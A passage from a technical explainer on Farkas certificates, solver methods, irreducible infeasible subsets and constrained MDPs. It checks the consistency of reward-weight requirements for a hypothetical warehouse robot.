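- **The origin lies outside the hull.** Let w be the point of the hull nearest to the origin. Every row a must satisfy a·w ≥ |w|², because otherwise a short step from w towards a would stay in the hull and end nearer to the origin. Since |w|² is positive, w is a witness.

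The proof of Farkas' lemma uses the set of all right-hand sides x for which some w satisfies Aw ≥ x. If c lies outside this convex set, a hyperplane through the origin separates the two. Let y be perpendicular to the hyperplane, with yᵀc > 0 and yᵀx ≤ 0 for every x in the set. Lowering any entry of x keeps x in the set, so a negative entry in y would let yᵀx grow without limit, which is impossible. The set also contains Aw and −Aw for every w, so yᵀA must be zero. The separation works because the set includes its own boundary, but the corresponding set for curved constraints may not include its boundary.

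The hull also gives the size of the best margin. For any non-negative multipliers y that add up to 1, adding the scaled constraints gives ε ≤ (yᵀA)·w. Since every weight is between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most the sum of the absolute values of the entries of yᵀA. This sum is therefore an upper bound on the margin, and by linear programming duality, the smallest such bound equals the best margin. With the relaxed work requirement, the multipliers 6/11, 2/11 and 3/11 give the point (0, 0, 1/11), so the margin is at most 1/11.

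These lemmas assume finite coefficients, but a designer may want to require that no number of tasks can justify a breakage. To do this, the designer replaces the 2 in the care requirement with infinity. If the weights can't be negative, the care requirement then holds only when t = 0, so the robot gets no reward for its tasks and the work requirement fails. Dvorak and Kolmogorov extend Farkas' lemma to systems with infinite coefficients and nonnegative unknowns under four conditions, one of which is that no row contains both plus and minus infinity. They give counterexamples showing that the lemma fails if any of the four is dropped.

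### How different methods find the multipliers

Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes one weight at a time. According to the documentation of Mathlib, the mathematical library of the proof assistant Lean, the procedure sorts the inequalities by whether the weight's coefficient is positive, negative or zero, then scales and adds every positive–negative pair so that the weight cancels. For the robot, s has a positive coefficient in obedience and a negative one in work, so adding obedience to twice work eliminates s and gives 6t − 3b > 0. Adding three times care gives the contradiction 0 > 0, with multipliers (3, 1, 2) for care, obedience and work. If no contradiction appears, the procedure can build a witness by choosing values for the weights in the reverse order of their elimination.

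This works well by hand, but the number of inequalities can grow very quickly. If 20 inequalities split evenly at every step, the first elimination leaves 100, the second 2,500 and the third more than 1.5 million. Many of these are redundant, but identifying them takes extra computation.

The simplex method avoids this growth by working with the original constraints. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (Casablanca, Sidaway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as moving from one vertex of the feasible region to another while improving the objective. At each vertex, the method computes a multiplier for every constraint to decide whether another move would help. When no move helps, those multipliers prove that the current vertex is optimal. In the margin program, they therefore provide the certificate when the optimum is zero. For a general system Aw ≥ c, the method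 may have no vertex to start from, so it first solves an auxiliary problem that always has one. If solving it shows that the violations can't all be removed, the resulting multipliers are a Farkas certificate.

The same computation that shows a system has no solution can also produce the multipliers. *Efficient Generation of Correctness Certificates for the Abstract Domain of Polyhedra* (2013), a paper on program analysis, uses a simplex variant that returns them as soon as it finds no solution. Earlier proposals first tested for a solution and then solved another linear program to get the multipliers. *Goldfarb-Idnani Revisited* (2026) makes a similar observation about a solver for quadratic objectives, which could be used to find the smallest weights that satisfy Aw ≥ 1. The solver adds violated constraints one at a time and stops when a new constraint conflicts with those it already enforces.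 By then it has expressed the new row in terms of the old ones. For the robot, the care row equals −1/3 times the obedience row minus 2/3 times the work row. Moving everything to one side gives multipliers of 1, 1/3 and 2/3, which are (3, 1, 2) divided by three.

An interior-point method moves through the interior of the region and solves a system of linear equations at each step. It also yields certificates with little extra work, according to *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming* (Applegate, Díaz and colleagues, 2021). Its multipliers are approximate because the method approaches its answer without reaching it exactly. They also tend to be positive on every constraint that takes part in any conflict, whereas a simplex certificate usually involves fewer constraints. In either case, the constraints with positive multipliers need not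 form a minimal conflicting subset.

### Certificates from a method that diverges

First-order methods use the constraint matrix only to multiply vectors, so they suit very large problems and graphics processors. Applegate and colleagues study one such method, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which alternately updates the unknowns and the multipliers. If the constraints conflict, the multipliers do not converge.

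Suppose the constraints are x ≥ 3 and x ≤ 2, and each step adds 0.1 times a constraint's current violation to its multiplier. The point x = 2.5 violates each constraint by 0.5. If the multipliers are equal, they push x equally in opposite directions, so x stays at 2.5 and each multiplier grows by 0.05 per step. Starting from zero, the multipliers reach (5, 5) after 100 steps. Dividing by the number of steps gives (0.05, 0.05), which is proportional to the certificate (1, 1).

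Applegate and colleagues prove that in every infeasible linear program, if the step sizes are small enough, the multipliers diverge in a fixed direction, and that direction is a certificate of infeasibility. They propose three ways to estimate it: the change in the last step, the current values divided by the number of steps, and a scaled average of all the values so far. A solver can test these estimates from time to time with almost no extra computation.

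The error of the second and third estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps. The error of the last change can shrink more slowly at first, but it falls geometrically once the method has settled which unknowns stay at zero, under a condition that excludes certain borderline cases. In tests on infeasible linear programs from the public Netlib collection, the last change was the fastest estimate on four problems, though the number of steps before the fast phase began varied by several orders of magnitude. On two others, the last change took at least twice as many steps as the divided values to reach an error of 10⁻⁸. Applegate and colleagues chose these six problems to illustrate the two patterns, so the results don't show how often each occurs, but they support the recommendation that solvers check both estimates.

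Applegate and colleagues credit Banjac and colleagues (2019) with a related result for the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), another first-order method. The direction in which ADMM diverges also gives a certificate, including for convex quadratic problems with conic constraints. Practical tests for ADMM often declare infeasibility when several quantities fall within user-set tolerances. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) proposes a test that needs no such tolerances and is exact to within machine precision. The test projects the gap between the method's two current estimates onto combinations of the constraint rows and checks whether the result is a certificate. One iteration was enough for many of the problems tried.

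The margin program never makes these methods diverge, because it always has a solution. To detect infeasibility from divergence, a designer must give the solver Aw ≥ 1 instead. Infeasible constraints also cause the rising multipliers in constrained training. But the theorem for PDHG relies on linear constraints, so the multipliers from training a neural network do not prove that the constraints are infeasible.

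| Method | If a solution exists | If none exists | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier–Motzkin | A witness, built one weight at a time | Exact multipliers, if the arithmetic is exact | The number of inequalities can explode |
| Simplex | A vertex of the feasible region | Multipliers from the last vertex | Linear equations at every vertex |
| Interior point | A point near the optimum | Approximate multipliers | A large linear system at every step |
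| PDHG and ADMM | An approximate solution | Approximate multipliers from the direction of divergence | Many inexpensive steps |

### Why checking is cheaper than finding

Finding a certificate that Aw > 0 has no solution means finding multipliers y ≥ 0 that add up to 1 and satisfy yᵀA = 0. This is a linear program, so it is about as hard as deciding feasibility. To check a certificate, a reviewer only needs to confirm that no multiplier is negative, at least one is positive, and yᵀA is zero. Computing yᵀA takes nine multiplications for the robot and 100,000 for a system with 1,000 constraints on 100 weights, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

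A certificate can also be much shorter than the list of constraints. If the origin lies in the convex hull of a set of points in k dimensions, it lies in the convex hull of at most k + 1 of them. A list of 1,000 conflicting constraints on three weights therefore has a certificate with at most four positive multipliers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses bounds of this kind to compress the certificates a network verifier stores.

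### Why a floating-point multiplier is not yet a proof

Most solvers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. In the usual double precision, each operation can introduce a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶. This is harmless for most purposes, but a certificate depends on exact cancellation.

Suppose a solver with four decimal places returns the robot's multipliers as 0.5, 0.1667 and 0.3333. Adding the scaled requirements gives

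−0.0001t − 0.0001b + 0.0001s > 0

The weights (1, 1, 3) satisfy this, so it isn't a contradiction. More digits would shrink the leftover but not eliminate it, because 1/6 and 1/3 have no finite decimal or binary expansion. A floating-point check could also round the leftover to zero and accept a false certificate.

Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, warn that solvers for problems with whole-number variables occasionally return wrong answers because they rely on floating-point linear programming. This can happen even when all the coefficients and solution values are small integers. The paper gives an example on which many leading solvers of the time failed.

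*Goldfarb-Idnani Revisited* treats rounding error as easier to distinguish from a real conflict. It argues that the geometry of the constraints determines the size of a real conflict, which will therefore usually be orders of magnitude larger than rounding error. This is plausible for many engineering problems, but it can fail, as it does for the robot's requirements. The weights (1, 2, 3) make every requirement an exact tie, so they fail the strict inequalities by no measurable amount. Using Aw ≥ 1 makes the conflict visible, because every choice of weights then misses at least one constraint by 1 or more. But if the designer relaxes the work requirement very slightly, to 3.0001t > s, the list becomes feasible and Aw ≥ 1 requires a stop weight of about 90,000. The rescaling replaces a tiny margin with very large weights, and a solver may have trouble with either.

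### Repairing a certificate with exact fractions

One remedy is to turn the multipliers into fractions and repeat the check exactly. If all the coefficients are fractions and a certificate exists, then a certificate made of fractions also exists. Lecture slides from the University of Southern Denmark explain that this is because the simplex method uses only ordinary arithmetic, which turns fractions into fractions. The checker must also use the designer's original coefficients, because a computer that stores a discount factor of 0.9 in binary stores a number slightly different from 9/10.

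Two methods are commonly used to recover the fractions. Rational reconstruction searches for a simple fraction near each floating-point value, such as 1/6 near 0.1667. Basis verification uses the solver only to identify which constraints matter, then solves the corresponding equations exactly. For the robot, those equations are −2y₁ + 3y₃ = 0, y₁ − 3y₂ = 0, 2y₂ − y₃ = 0 and y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 1, and their only solution is (1/2, 1/6, 1/3).

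Exact solvers do most of the search in floating point because arithmetic with long fractions is slow. QSopt_ex repeats the search with more digits until an exact check succeeds. SoPlex keeps ordinary precision and repeatedly solves for a correction to the remaining error. *Linear Programming using Limited-Precision Oracles* (2019) compared QSopt_ex with two variants of SoPlex. Both variants solved more problems than QSopt_ex, which sometimes ran out of memory, and the variant with basis verification was the fastest. Both variants failed on seven problems because their floating-point solver was not good enough.

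Adding digits isn't always enough, because a simplex solver also uses tolerances to decide whether a small number counts as zero, and a poor tolerance can lead it to the wrong vertex. Casablanca and colleagues prove that for each problem there are precision and tolerance settings that make the floating-point method follow the same path as exact arithmetic. Their algorithm can also stop early, once exact checks show that the best objective value lies between two bounds that differ by no more than a chosen δ. If a designer using the margin program stops with bounds of 0 and 0.0003 on the best margin, they know the margin is small but not whether the requirements are compatible.

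### Repairing a certificate with bounds

The other remedy keeps the floating-point multipliers and accounts for the leftover. If each of the robot's weights is between −1 and 1, the leftover −0.0001t − 0.0001b + 0.0001s can't exceed 0.0003. The multipliers 0.5, 0.1667 and 0.3333 add up to 1, so no weights within these bounds can have a margin above 0.0003. If the designer requires a margin of at least 0.01, this proves, without using fractions, that the constraints can't all be satisfied.

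The computer must not underestimate the 0.0003. Neumaier and Shcherbina use directed rounding, which always rounds towards the safe side, and interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every calculation. Keil's *Verified Linear Programming* presents Jansson's version of the same bound, which multiplies each leftover coefficient by the limit on its variable. When every variable has finite limits, the number of operations grows only with the square of the problem's size.

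The method works only with reasonably small limits on the weights. If the weights could be as large as a million, the same leftover could reach 300 and the multipliers would prove nothing useful. The method also cannot show that the strict requirements conflict when the designer asks for no minimum margin, because changing the 3 in the work requirement to 3.0001 makes them compatible. To prove that conflict, the designer needs exact fractions and coefficients that are known exactly rather than estimated.

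### Checking certificates in a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Several of them use Farkas certificates to prove statements about inequalities. In Coq, one such tool calls an external search program, or oracle, to look for a combination of the assumptions that equals −1. The assumptions make the combination non-negative, so this is a contradiction. Coq then simplifies the combination and checks that it equals −1. A faulty oracle can therefore make the tool fail, but it can't make Coq accept a false statement. Lean's tool for linear inequalities similarly separates searching from checking, and offers both Fourier–Motzkin and simplex oracles.

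A checker needs only the easy direction of Farkas' lemma. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proves only that direction, using the proof assistant Imandra. Dvorak and Kolmogorov prove both directions in Lean. Bottesch, Haslbeck and Thiemann (2019), in *Farkas' Lemma and Motzkin's Transposition Theorem*, derive both from a verified simplex algorithm in the proof assistant Isabelle. Motzkin's theorem covers systems that mix strict and non-strict inequalities, such as the robot's strict requirements together with limits on the size of its weights.

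## Finding which constraints conflict and what to relax

A designer with 500 constraints on ten reward weights can't tell which constraints to change just from knowing that they are infeasible. A certificate narrows the search, because constraints with a multiplier of zero aren't part of the contradiction. But it may still include more constraints than are necessary for a contradiction. A minimal conflicting subset, which is an infeasible set of constraints that becomes feasible if any one of them is removed, is more useful. Operations researchers call it an irreducible infeasible subset, or IIS.

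The warehouse robot's three requirements, care (b > 2t), obedience (2s > 3b) and work (3t > s), form a minimal conflicting subset. The three conflict because multiplying them by 3, 1 and 2 and adding the results gives 0 > 0. Each pair has a witness, which is a set of parameter values that satisfies both requirements. Anyone can check a minimal conflicting subset of k constraints in the same way, using one certificate (the multipliers) and k witnesses, each satisfying all but one of the constraints.

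A longer list can contain several conflicts. Suppose the designer adds two requirements:

- **Purpose: t > 0.** Finishing a task must earn something.
- **Slow floor: 2t > s.** On one floor the robot finishes only two tasks in the time it takes to provoke a stop request and obey it. Those two tasks must still earn more.

The list now has two minimal conflicting subsets, both mentioned earlier. One is the original trio. The other consists of purpose, care, obedience and slow floor, with multipliers (2, 3, 1, 2).

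### From multipliers to a conflict

Gleeson and Ryan showed in *Identifying Minimally Infeasible Subsystems of Inequalities* how to identify minimal conflicting subsets from the certificates. For strict requirements like the robot's, the certificates whose multipliers add up to 1 form a polytope. Each vertex corresponds to exactly one minimal conflicting subset, made up of the constraints with positive multipliers at that vertex. Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002), in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*, state the theorem for any infeasible linear system.

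With the five requirements in the order purpose, care, obedience, work, slow floor, the vertices are (0, 1/2, 1/6, 1/3, 0) and (1/4, 3/8, 1/8, 0, 1/4). Every other certificate lies on the segment between them and involves all five requirements. Such a certificate also proves infeasibility, but a designer who used it to diagnose the conflict would suspect too many constraints.

A vertex uses no more constraints than it needs. If a certificate y uses more than it needs, another certificate z uses only some of y's constraints. Subtracting as much of z from y as possible without making any multiplier negative leaves a remainder that, scaled back up, is also a certificate. So y is a mixture of two other certificates and can't be a vertex.

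Whether a solver returns a vertex depends on how the designer poses the problem. A simplex solver running the margin program returns one, at least in exact arithmetic. Minimising the total violation instead caps every multiplier at 1, which can merge separate conflicts. Given x ≥ 3, x ≤ 2, z ≥ 3 and z ≤ 2, the solver then returns a multiplier of 1 for all four constraints, although the conflict over x is separate from the conflict over z.

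Listing every minimal conflicting subset is rarely practical. Suppose a faulty specification ranks ten values in a circle, each above the next and the last above the first, and two departments each write all ten comparisons. These 20 constraints contain 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal conflicting subsets, because each subset needs all ten comparisons and can take each one from either department. Finding the smallest conflicting subset is also hard. Amaldi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding one within any constant factor of the smallest size.

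### The deletion filter

Finding one conflict is much easier. The deletion filter, which Chinneck traces to work by Dravnieks in 1989, goes through an infeasible list once. It drops each constraint in turn and tests the rest. If they are still infeasible, the constraint stays out. If they have become feasible, the constraint goes back in. For the robot's five requirements the tests run as follows:

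| Dropped | Still in the list | Result of the test | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Care, obedience, work, slow floor | Infeasible, by the multipliers (3, 1, 2, 0) | Leave out |
| Care | Obedience, work, slow floor | Feasible, with witness (2, 1, 3) | Put back |
| Obedience | Care, work, slow floor | Feasible, with witness (1, 3, 1) | Put back |
| Work | Care, obedience, slow floor | Feasible, with witness (−1, −1.9, −2.5) | Put back |
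| Slow floor | Care, obedience, work | Infeasible, by the multipliers (3, 1, 2) | Leave out |

The care, obedience and work constraints remain. The filter solves one linear program per constraint, so 500 constraints take 500 programs on top of the one that detected the conflict. Each program is nearly identical to the one before, so the solver can save work by starting from the previous solution. Chinneck says that for linear programs the filter usually takes a small fraction of the time needed to detect infeasibility.

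The designer can shorten the run by first discarding every constraint with a zero multiplier. With ten weights, a certificate needs at most eleven positive multipliers, which leaves at most eleven tests instead of 500. SAS's *The Linear Programming Solver* documents this combination of a quick pass based on the multipliers and then the deletion filter to make sure the result is minimal. Chinneck warns that the quick pass tends to lead to longer conflicts. In his example, constraints A and B conflict, and so do B, C and D. While minimising the total violation, the solver shifts B far enough to hide the shorter conflict, leaving only the longer one.

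The order of the list determines which conflict the filter returns. If the designer had tested work before purpose, the filter would have dropped work and returned the four-constraint conflict instead. The filter is most likely to drop constraints that come early, so a designer who suspects the newest requirements should put them last.

An elastic filter solves fewer programs than the deletion filter when the conflict has few members. It first lets every constraint be violated for a penalty, then makes the violated ones rigid, and repeats until the problem becomes infeasible. Each round makes at least one more member of every conflict rigid, so if the smallest conflict has three members, three rounds and a final test are enough, however long the list of constraints. The rigid constraints may include some that don't belong to the conflict, and the deletion filter removes them.

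All of these methods rely on the solver giving the correct result for every test. If it reports that a feasible list is infeasible, the filter discards a constraint that is part of the conflict and may return a set whose constraints can all be satisfied together. The designer should therefore ask for an exact certificate for the final set.

### Why checking pairs isn't enough

Checking the robot's requirements in pairs misses both conflicts. Checking them in threes finds the conflict among the original three but misses the other, because any three of purpose, care, obedience and slow floor are compatible. Helly's theorem limits how large the groups need to be. Matoušek (2003) proves in *Introduction to Discrete Geometry* that, for any finite collection of at least n + 1 convex sets in n dimensions, if every n + 1 of them have a common point, then all of them do. With n parameters, therefore,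 an infeasible list of convex constraints always contains a conflict among at most n + 1 of them. The robot has three weights, so the limit is four, which is the size of its larger conflict.

The proof is short for four convex regions in the plane. Suppose every three of them overlap. For each region i, pick a point pᵢ that lies in the other three. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, its diagonals, say p₁p₂ and p₃p₄, cross at some point x. Both p₁ and p₂ lie in regions 3 and 4, so by convexity x does too. Similarly, p₃ and p₄ lie in regions 1 and 2, so x lies in all four regions. Otherwise, one point, say p₁, lies in the triangle formed by the others. All three corners lie in region 1, so by convexity p₁ does too, which puts it in all four regions.

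If 500 constraints on ten weights can't all be satisfied together, the theorem guarantees that some group of at most eleven already conflicts. This limits how many constraints the designer has to read to understand a conflict. The theorem is a poor search method, because there are about 10²² groups of eleven to check, while a single linear program can determine whether all 500 constraints are compatible.

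Both the convexity of the constraints and the finite length of the list matter. Without convexity, a dial with 500 positions could have 500 rules, each forbidding a different position. Any 499 rules leave one position open, so the rules conflict only when all 500 apply, even though there is just one parameter. With an infinite list, the constraints could be 0 < x < 1/k for every positive whole number k. Any finite number of these constraints have a common solution, but no x satisfies them all. For infinite lists, Matoušek's version of the theorem requires each set to be bounded and to include its boundary.

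Dividing the review between teams can hide a conflict from every team. Amaldi and colleagues note that any infeasible list of linear constraints can be split into two feasible lists, provided that no constraint is impossible by itself. For the robot, the weights (1, 3, 5) satisfy the purpose, care and obedience constraints, and the opposite weights (−1, −3, −5) satisfy the work and slow floor constraints. Two teams with these lists could each correctly report that their own constraints are consistent.

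### Relaxing constraints by a measured amount

Once the designer knows the conflict, something in it has to give. An elastic constraint has its own slack variable, a non-negative number that measures how far the constraint falls short. Setting every margin of the original trio to 1, the elastic versions are

b − 2t + e₁ ≥ 1
2s − 3b + e₂ ≥ 1
3t − s + e₃ ≥ 1

The certificate shows how much slack is necessary. Multiplying the lines by 3, 1 and 2 and adding them cancels the weights and leaves

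3e₁ + e₂ + 2e₃ ≥ 6

If only one requirement gives way, care needs 2 units of slack, obedience 6 and work 3. Each of these amounts is also sufficient:

| Relaxed | Slack | Weights (t, b, s) | What the robot then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2 | (1, 1, 2) | Breaking an item to finish two extra tasks |
| Obedience | 6 | (1, 3, 2) | Ignoring two stop requests to save three items |
| Work | 3 | (1, 3, 5) | Provoking and obeying a stop request over finishing three tasks |

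A solver that minimises the total slack would relax care, but this result depends on how the designer scaled each requirement, so they shouldn't treat it as advice. Suppose they had compared ten broken items with twenty tasks and written care as 10b − 20t > 0. The requirement is the same, but the condition on the slacks becomes 0.3e₁ + e₂ + 2e₃ ≥ 3.3. Relaxing care alone now takes 11 units, obedience 3.3 and work 1.65, so the solver would relax work instead.

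Dividing each constraint by the length of its coefficient vector removes this accident, but the lengths still depend on the units of the features, such as whether breakage is measured by the number of items or by their price. The meaning of a slack also depends on the scale of the weights. With 2 units of slack on care, both (1, 1, 2) and (100, 199, 299) are solutions. An item is worth one task under the first and 1.99 tasks under the second, which almost meets the original requirement. A designer who wants to compare slacks should fix the scale first, for example by setting t = 1.

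The designer can also change the coefficients. If the requirements are written as b > pt, s > qb and s < rt, with t positive, they are compatible exactly when pq < r. The original values are p = 2, q = 1.5 and r = 3. Because pq equals r, raising r to 3.0001 was enough to remove the conflict, but errors in the feature counts could easily be larger than that margin.

No calculation can decide which of these changes is best. Allowing breakage requires the least slack, but a designer with fragile stock may consider it the worst change, and one who worries about control over the robot would accept almost any other change before relaxing obedience. Designers can express such priorities by penalizing some slacks more heavily than others, or by allowing certain constraints no slack at all. The solver then applies the designer's value judgement. *Finding a Useful Subset of Constraints for Analysis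 in an Infeasible Linear Program* similarly separates isolating the conflict, which algorithms do, from explaining the error, which people or "artificially intelligent assistants" have to do.

### Dropping as few constraints as possible

The designer can drop some requirements instead of loosening them, and keep the rest unchanged. The obvious procedure is to find a minimal conflicting subset, remove one of its constraints, and repeat until the list is feasible. An example from MathWorks automates this. The procedure always reaches a feasible list, but it may remove more constraints than necessary. If it drops work from the robot's five requirements, one conflict remains and it must drop another requirement. Dropping either care or obedience would have been enough, because each belongs to both conflicts.

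Finding the largest satisfiable subset of constraints is called the maximum feasible subsystem problem. It is NP-hard, and Chinneck credits Amaldi and Kann (1995) with showing that this holds even for homogeneous inequalities whose coefficients take only two values. The problem is hard because the designer must remove at least one constraint from every conflict, and the conflicts overlap and may be exponentially many.

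*A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) describes the same problem geometrically. Each row of coefficients is a point, and the goal is to find a plane through the origin with as many points as possible strictly on one side. The remaining points are the constraints to drop. The planes a·w = 0 divide weight space into regions, and the same constraints hold throughout each region, so a computer can check every region when there are few weights. With 500 constraints, three weights give at most 249,502 regions, but ten weights can give about 10¹⁹. *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension* (2009) proves that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of variables, which is strong evidence that no algorithm avoids this kind of growth.

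Satisfying half of the constraints is easy. For any weights w that leave no constraint tied, each constraint holds at either w or −w, so one of the two satisfies at least half of them. This is within a factor of two of the best possible, but the guarantee is of little use for safety. If dropping three constraints out of 500 would be enough, a method with the same guarantee might still drop 250. Amaldi and colleagues point out that the number of dropped constraints is much harder to approximate than the number kept.

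Practical methods are therefore heuristics. A quick one is to minimise the total slack and drop every constraint with nonzero slack. In one infeasible model that Chinneck lists, this would drop 212 constraints when dropping one was enough, because the smallest total slack can be spread over many constraints.

His own heuristic removes constraints one by one. It minimises the total slack, tries removing each constraint with a non-zero multiplier, and permanently drops the one whose removal lowers the total most. Removing a constraint that belongs to several conflicts usually lowers the total a lot, so the method tends to drop constraints like care and obedience. A faster version estimates each reduction by multiplying the constraint's violation by its multiplier, and drops the constraint with the highest product.

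Chinneck tested both versions on nine classification problems, where each data point adds a constraint that it must lie on the correct side of a plane. The full version satisfied 89.8% of the constraints on average and took 216 seconds, while the faster one satisfied 89.5% in 2.3 seconds. *Faster Maximum Feasible Subsystem Solutions for Dense Constraint Matrices* (Fakhar Firouzeh, Chinneck and Rajan, 2021) saves more time by dropping several constraints at once when their scores are similar, and also reports better accuracy on 20 such problems. These results only compare the heuristics with one another, so they don't show how far any of them falls short of the true maximum.

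A maximum feasible subset also treats all constraints as equally important unless the designer weights them. Without weights, a solver would drop one rule about stop requests to keep two about the order of deliveries.

### How many constraints n weights can bear

The count of regions also gives a yardstick for how many constraints a designer can expect to satisfy. In 1965 Thomas Cover used it to find how many ways of dividing m points into two classes a plane through the origin can achieve. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a proof that adds one point at a time. In terms of constraints, let N(m, n) be the number of regions that m planes through the origin make in n dimensions. A further plane splits some of these regions in two. The number it splits equals the number of regions that the old planes mark out on the new plane itself, which has one dimension fewer.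 Hence

N(m + 1, n) = N(m, n) + N(m, n − 1)

and the solution is N(m, n) = 2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)], where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from a. For example, three lines through the origin cut the plane into six sectors, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6.

Each constraint can point either way across its plane, so m planes allow 2ᵐ different lists of constraints. A list is feasible exactly when some region lies on the required side of every plane, so N(m, n) of the lists are feasible. If all of them are equally likely, the probability of feasibility is

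P = 2^(1−m) × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)]

Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the count to Schläfli in the 19th century and the probability to Wendel. The result assumes that each constraint is as likely as its reverse and that the coefficient vectors are in general position, so that any n of them are linearly independent. Beyond these assumptions, the distribution of the coefficients doesn't matter.

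For ten weights, the probability falls quickly once the constraints outnumber the weights by more than two to one:

| Random constraints on ten weights | Probability that all can hold |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 0.05% |

The probability that m random constraints on n weights can all be satisfied together is exactly one half when m = 2n, because the sum then contains the first half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients. For 500 random constraints on ten weights, the probability is below 10⁻¹³⁰. It would be one half with 250 weights.

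Real safety constraints are not random, so the formula can be badly wrong about them in either direction. If all the requirements come from a single consistent reward, that reward satisfies them however many there are. The robot's original three constraints show the opposite error. Three random constraints on three weights are always compatible, but the robot's can conflict because their coefficient vectors are linearly dependent and so not in general position. Requirements that compare only two or three features at a time easily form cycles like this one. Real requirements are also rarely as likely as their reverse, since designers don't choose at random whether breakages are good or bad. Many are near-duplicates, so a list of 40 may restrict the weights no more than a list of 15.

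Comparing the number of requirements with the number of weights also helps a designer interpret a finding that the requirements are compatible. If 40 quite different requirements on ten weights are compatible, this is unlikely to be luck and suggests that they reflect a common set of priorities. Compatibility among only ten requirements on ten weights is almost no evidence of shared priorities, because ten arbitrary requirements would usually be compatible too.

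Adding features to the reward gives the designer more weights to choose, which can allow more constraints to be satisfied together. In the robot example, one extra feature removes both conflicts without relaxing any requirement. The conflicts arise because the reward treats a stop request that the robot provoked like any other. Let p be the weight on provoking a request. Work then becomes 3t > s + p and slow floor becomes 2t > s + p, while the other three requirements stay the same. The weights t = 1, b = 3, s = 5 and p = −4 satisfy all five. However, the designer now has to build a robot that can tell which stop requests it provoked, and this may be harder than choosing the weights.

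## Constraints on a policy in a known environment

Besides constraining reward weights, a designer can constrain the robot's behaviour directly, for example by requiring that it damage something on at most one errand in ten. A constrained MDP is an MDP with a list of such limits. Each limit assigns a cost to every state-action pair and caps the expected total cost over time. If the designer knows the environment's transition probabilities, they can use a linear program to check whether any policy satisfies all the limits. This requires a change of variables, because the limits aren't linear in the policy's action probabilities.

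### From action probabilities to frequencies

The warehouse robot can reach the loading bay by a long detour or by a ramp, and it can drive down the ramp fast or slowly. It falls if it drives down the ramp fast, and not otherwise. Let p be the probability that it takes the ramp, and q the probability that it drives fast if it does. The robot falls with probability pq, which the designer caps at 0.1. It never falls at (p, q) = (1, 0) or (0, 1), but halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5), it falls with probability 0.25, which is over the limit. The policies that satisfy the limit therefore don't form a convex set. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) also includes an example of a non-convex constrained MDP.

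The problem disappears if the unknowns are how often the robot takes each action. Listed in the order detour, ramp, slow, fast, the frequencies are (0, 1, 1, 0) for the first policy and (1, 0, 0, 0) for the second. Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0), describes a robot that takes the ramp half the time and always drives slowly on it, so it never falls. The probability of a fall is the fourth number, so the cap on it is a linear constraint.

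In an environment that goes on indefinitely, the occupancy measure plays the same role. For a state s and an action a, it is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …]

where Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1, so each is a share of discounted time. If c(s, a) is the cost of a state-action pair, the policy's expected discounted cost, scaled by the same factor, is the sum of c(s, a)d(s, a) over all pairs. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, prove the corresponding formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so each step contributes its cost times the probability of incurring it.

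Not every list of frequencies is possible, because the robot can only act in a state that it has reached. On the ramp, for instance, the frequencies of driving slowly and driving fast must add up to the frequency of taking the ramp. The general version is a flow constraint for each state s:

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

The left-hand side is the share of time the robot spends in s. On the right, ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum, over all pairs (s′, a′), counts arrivals from every state, including s. Together with d ≥ 0, these equations define a polytope.

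Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the standard result that this polytope contains the occupancy measures of all policies and nothing else. To recover a policy from a solution, the designer divides each entry by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ d(s, a)

For the averaged frequencies above, the probability of driving fast on the ramp is 0/0.5 = 0. If the robot never visits a state, that state's total frequency is zero and the policy there can be anything. The frequencies of a policy that remembers the past also satisfy the flow constraints, so memory can't resolve a conflict between limits on expected discounted costs.

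### How the starting state matters

Suppose the robot from the earlier example, which moves between a dry square and a wet one with γ = 0.9, may spend at most 5% of its discounted time on the wet square. Let β be the probability that it starts there. Arrivals can't be negative, so the flow constraint makes the wet square's share of discounted time at least 0.1β. A robot that leaves the wet square immediately if it starts there, and then stays on the dry one, achieves exactly this share. The limit can therefore be met if and only if β is at most 0.5.

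At β = 0.5, the limit holds only on average. A robot that starts on the wet square spends 10% of its discounted time there, and one that starts on the dry square spends none. A designer who wants the limit to hold from every starting state must impose it separately for each.

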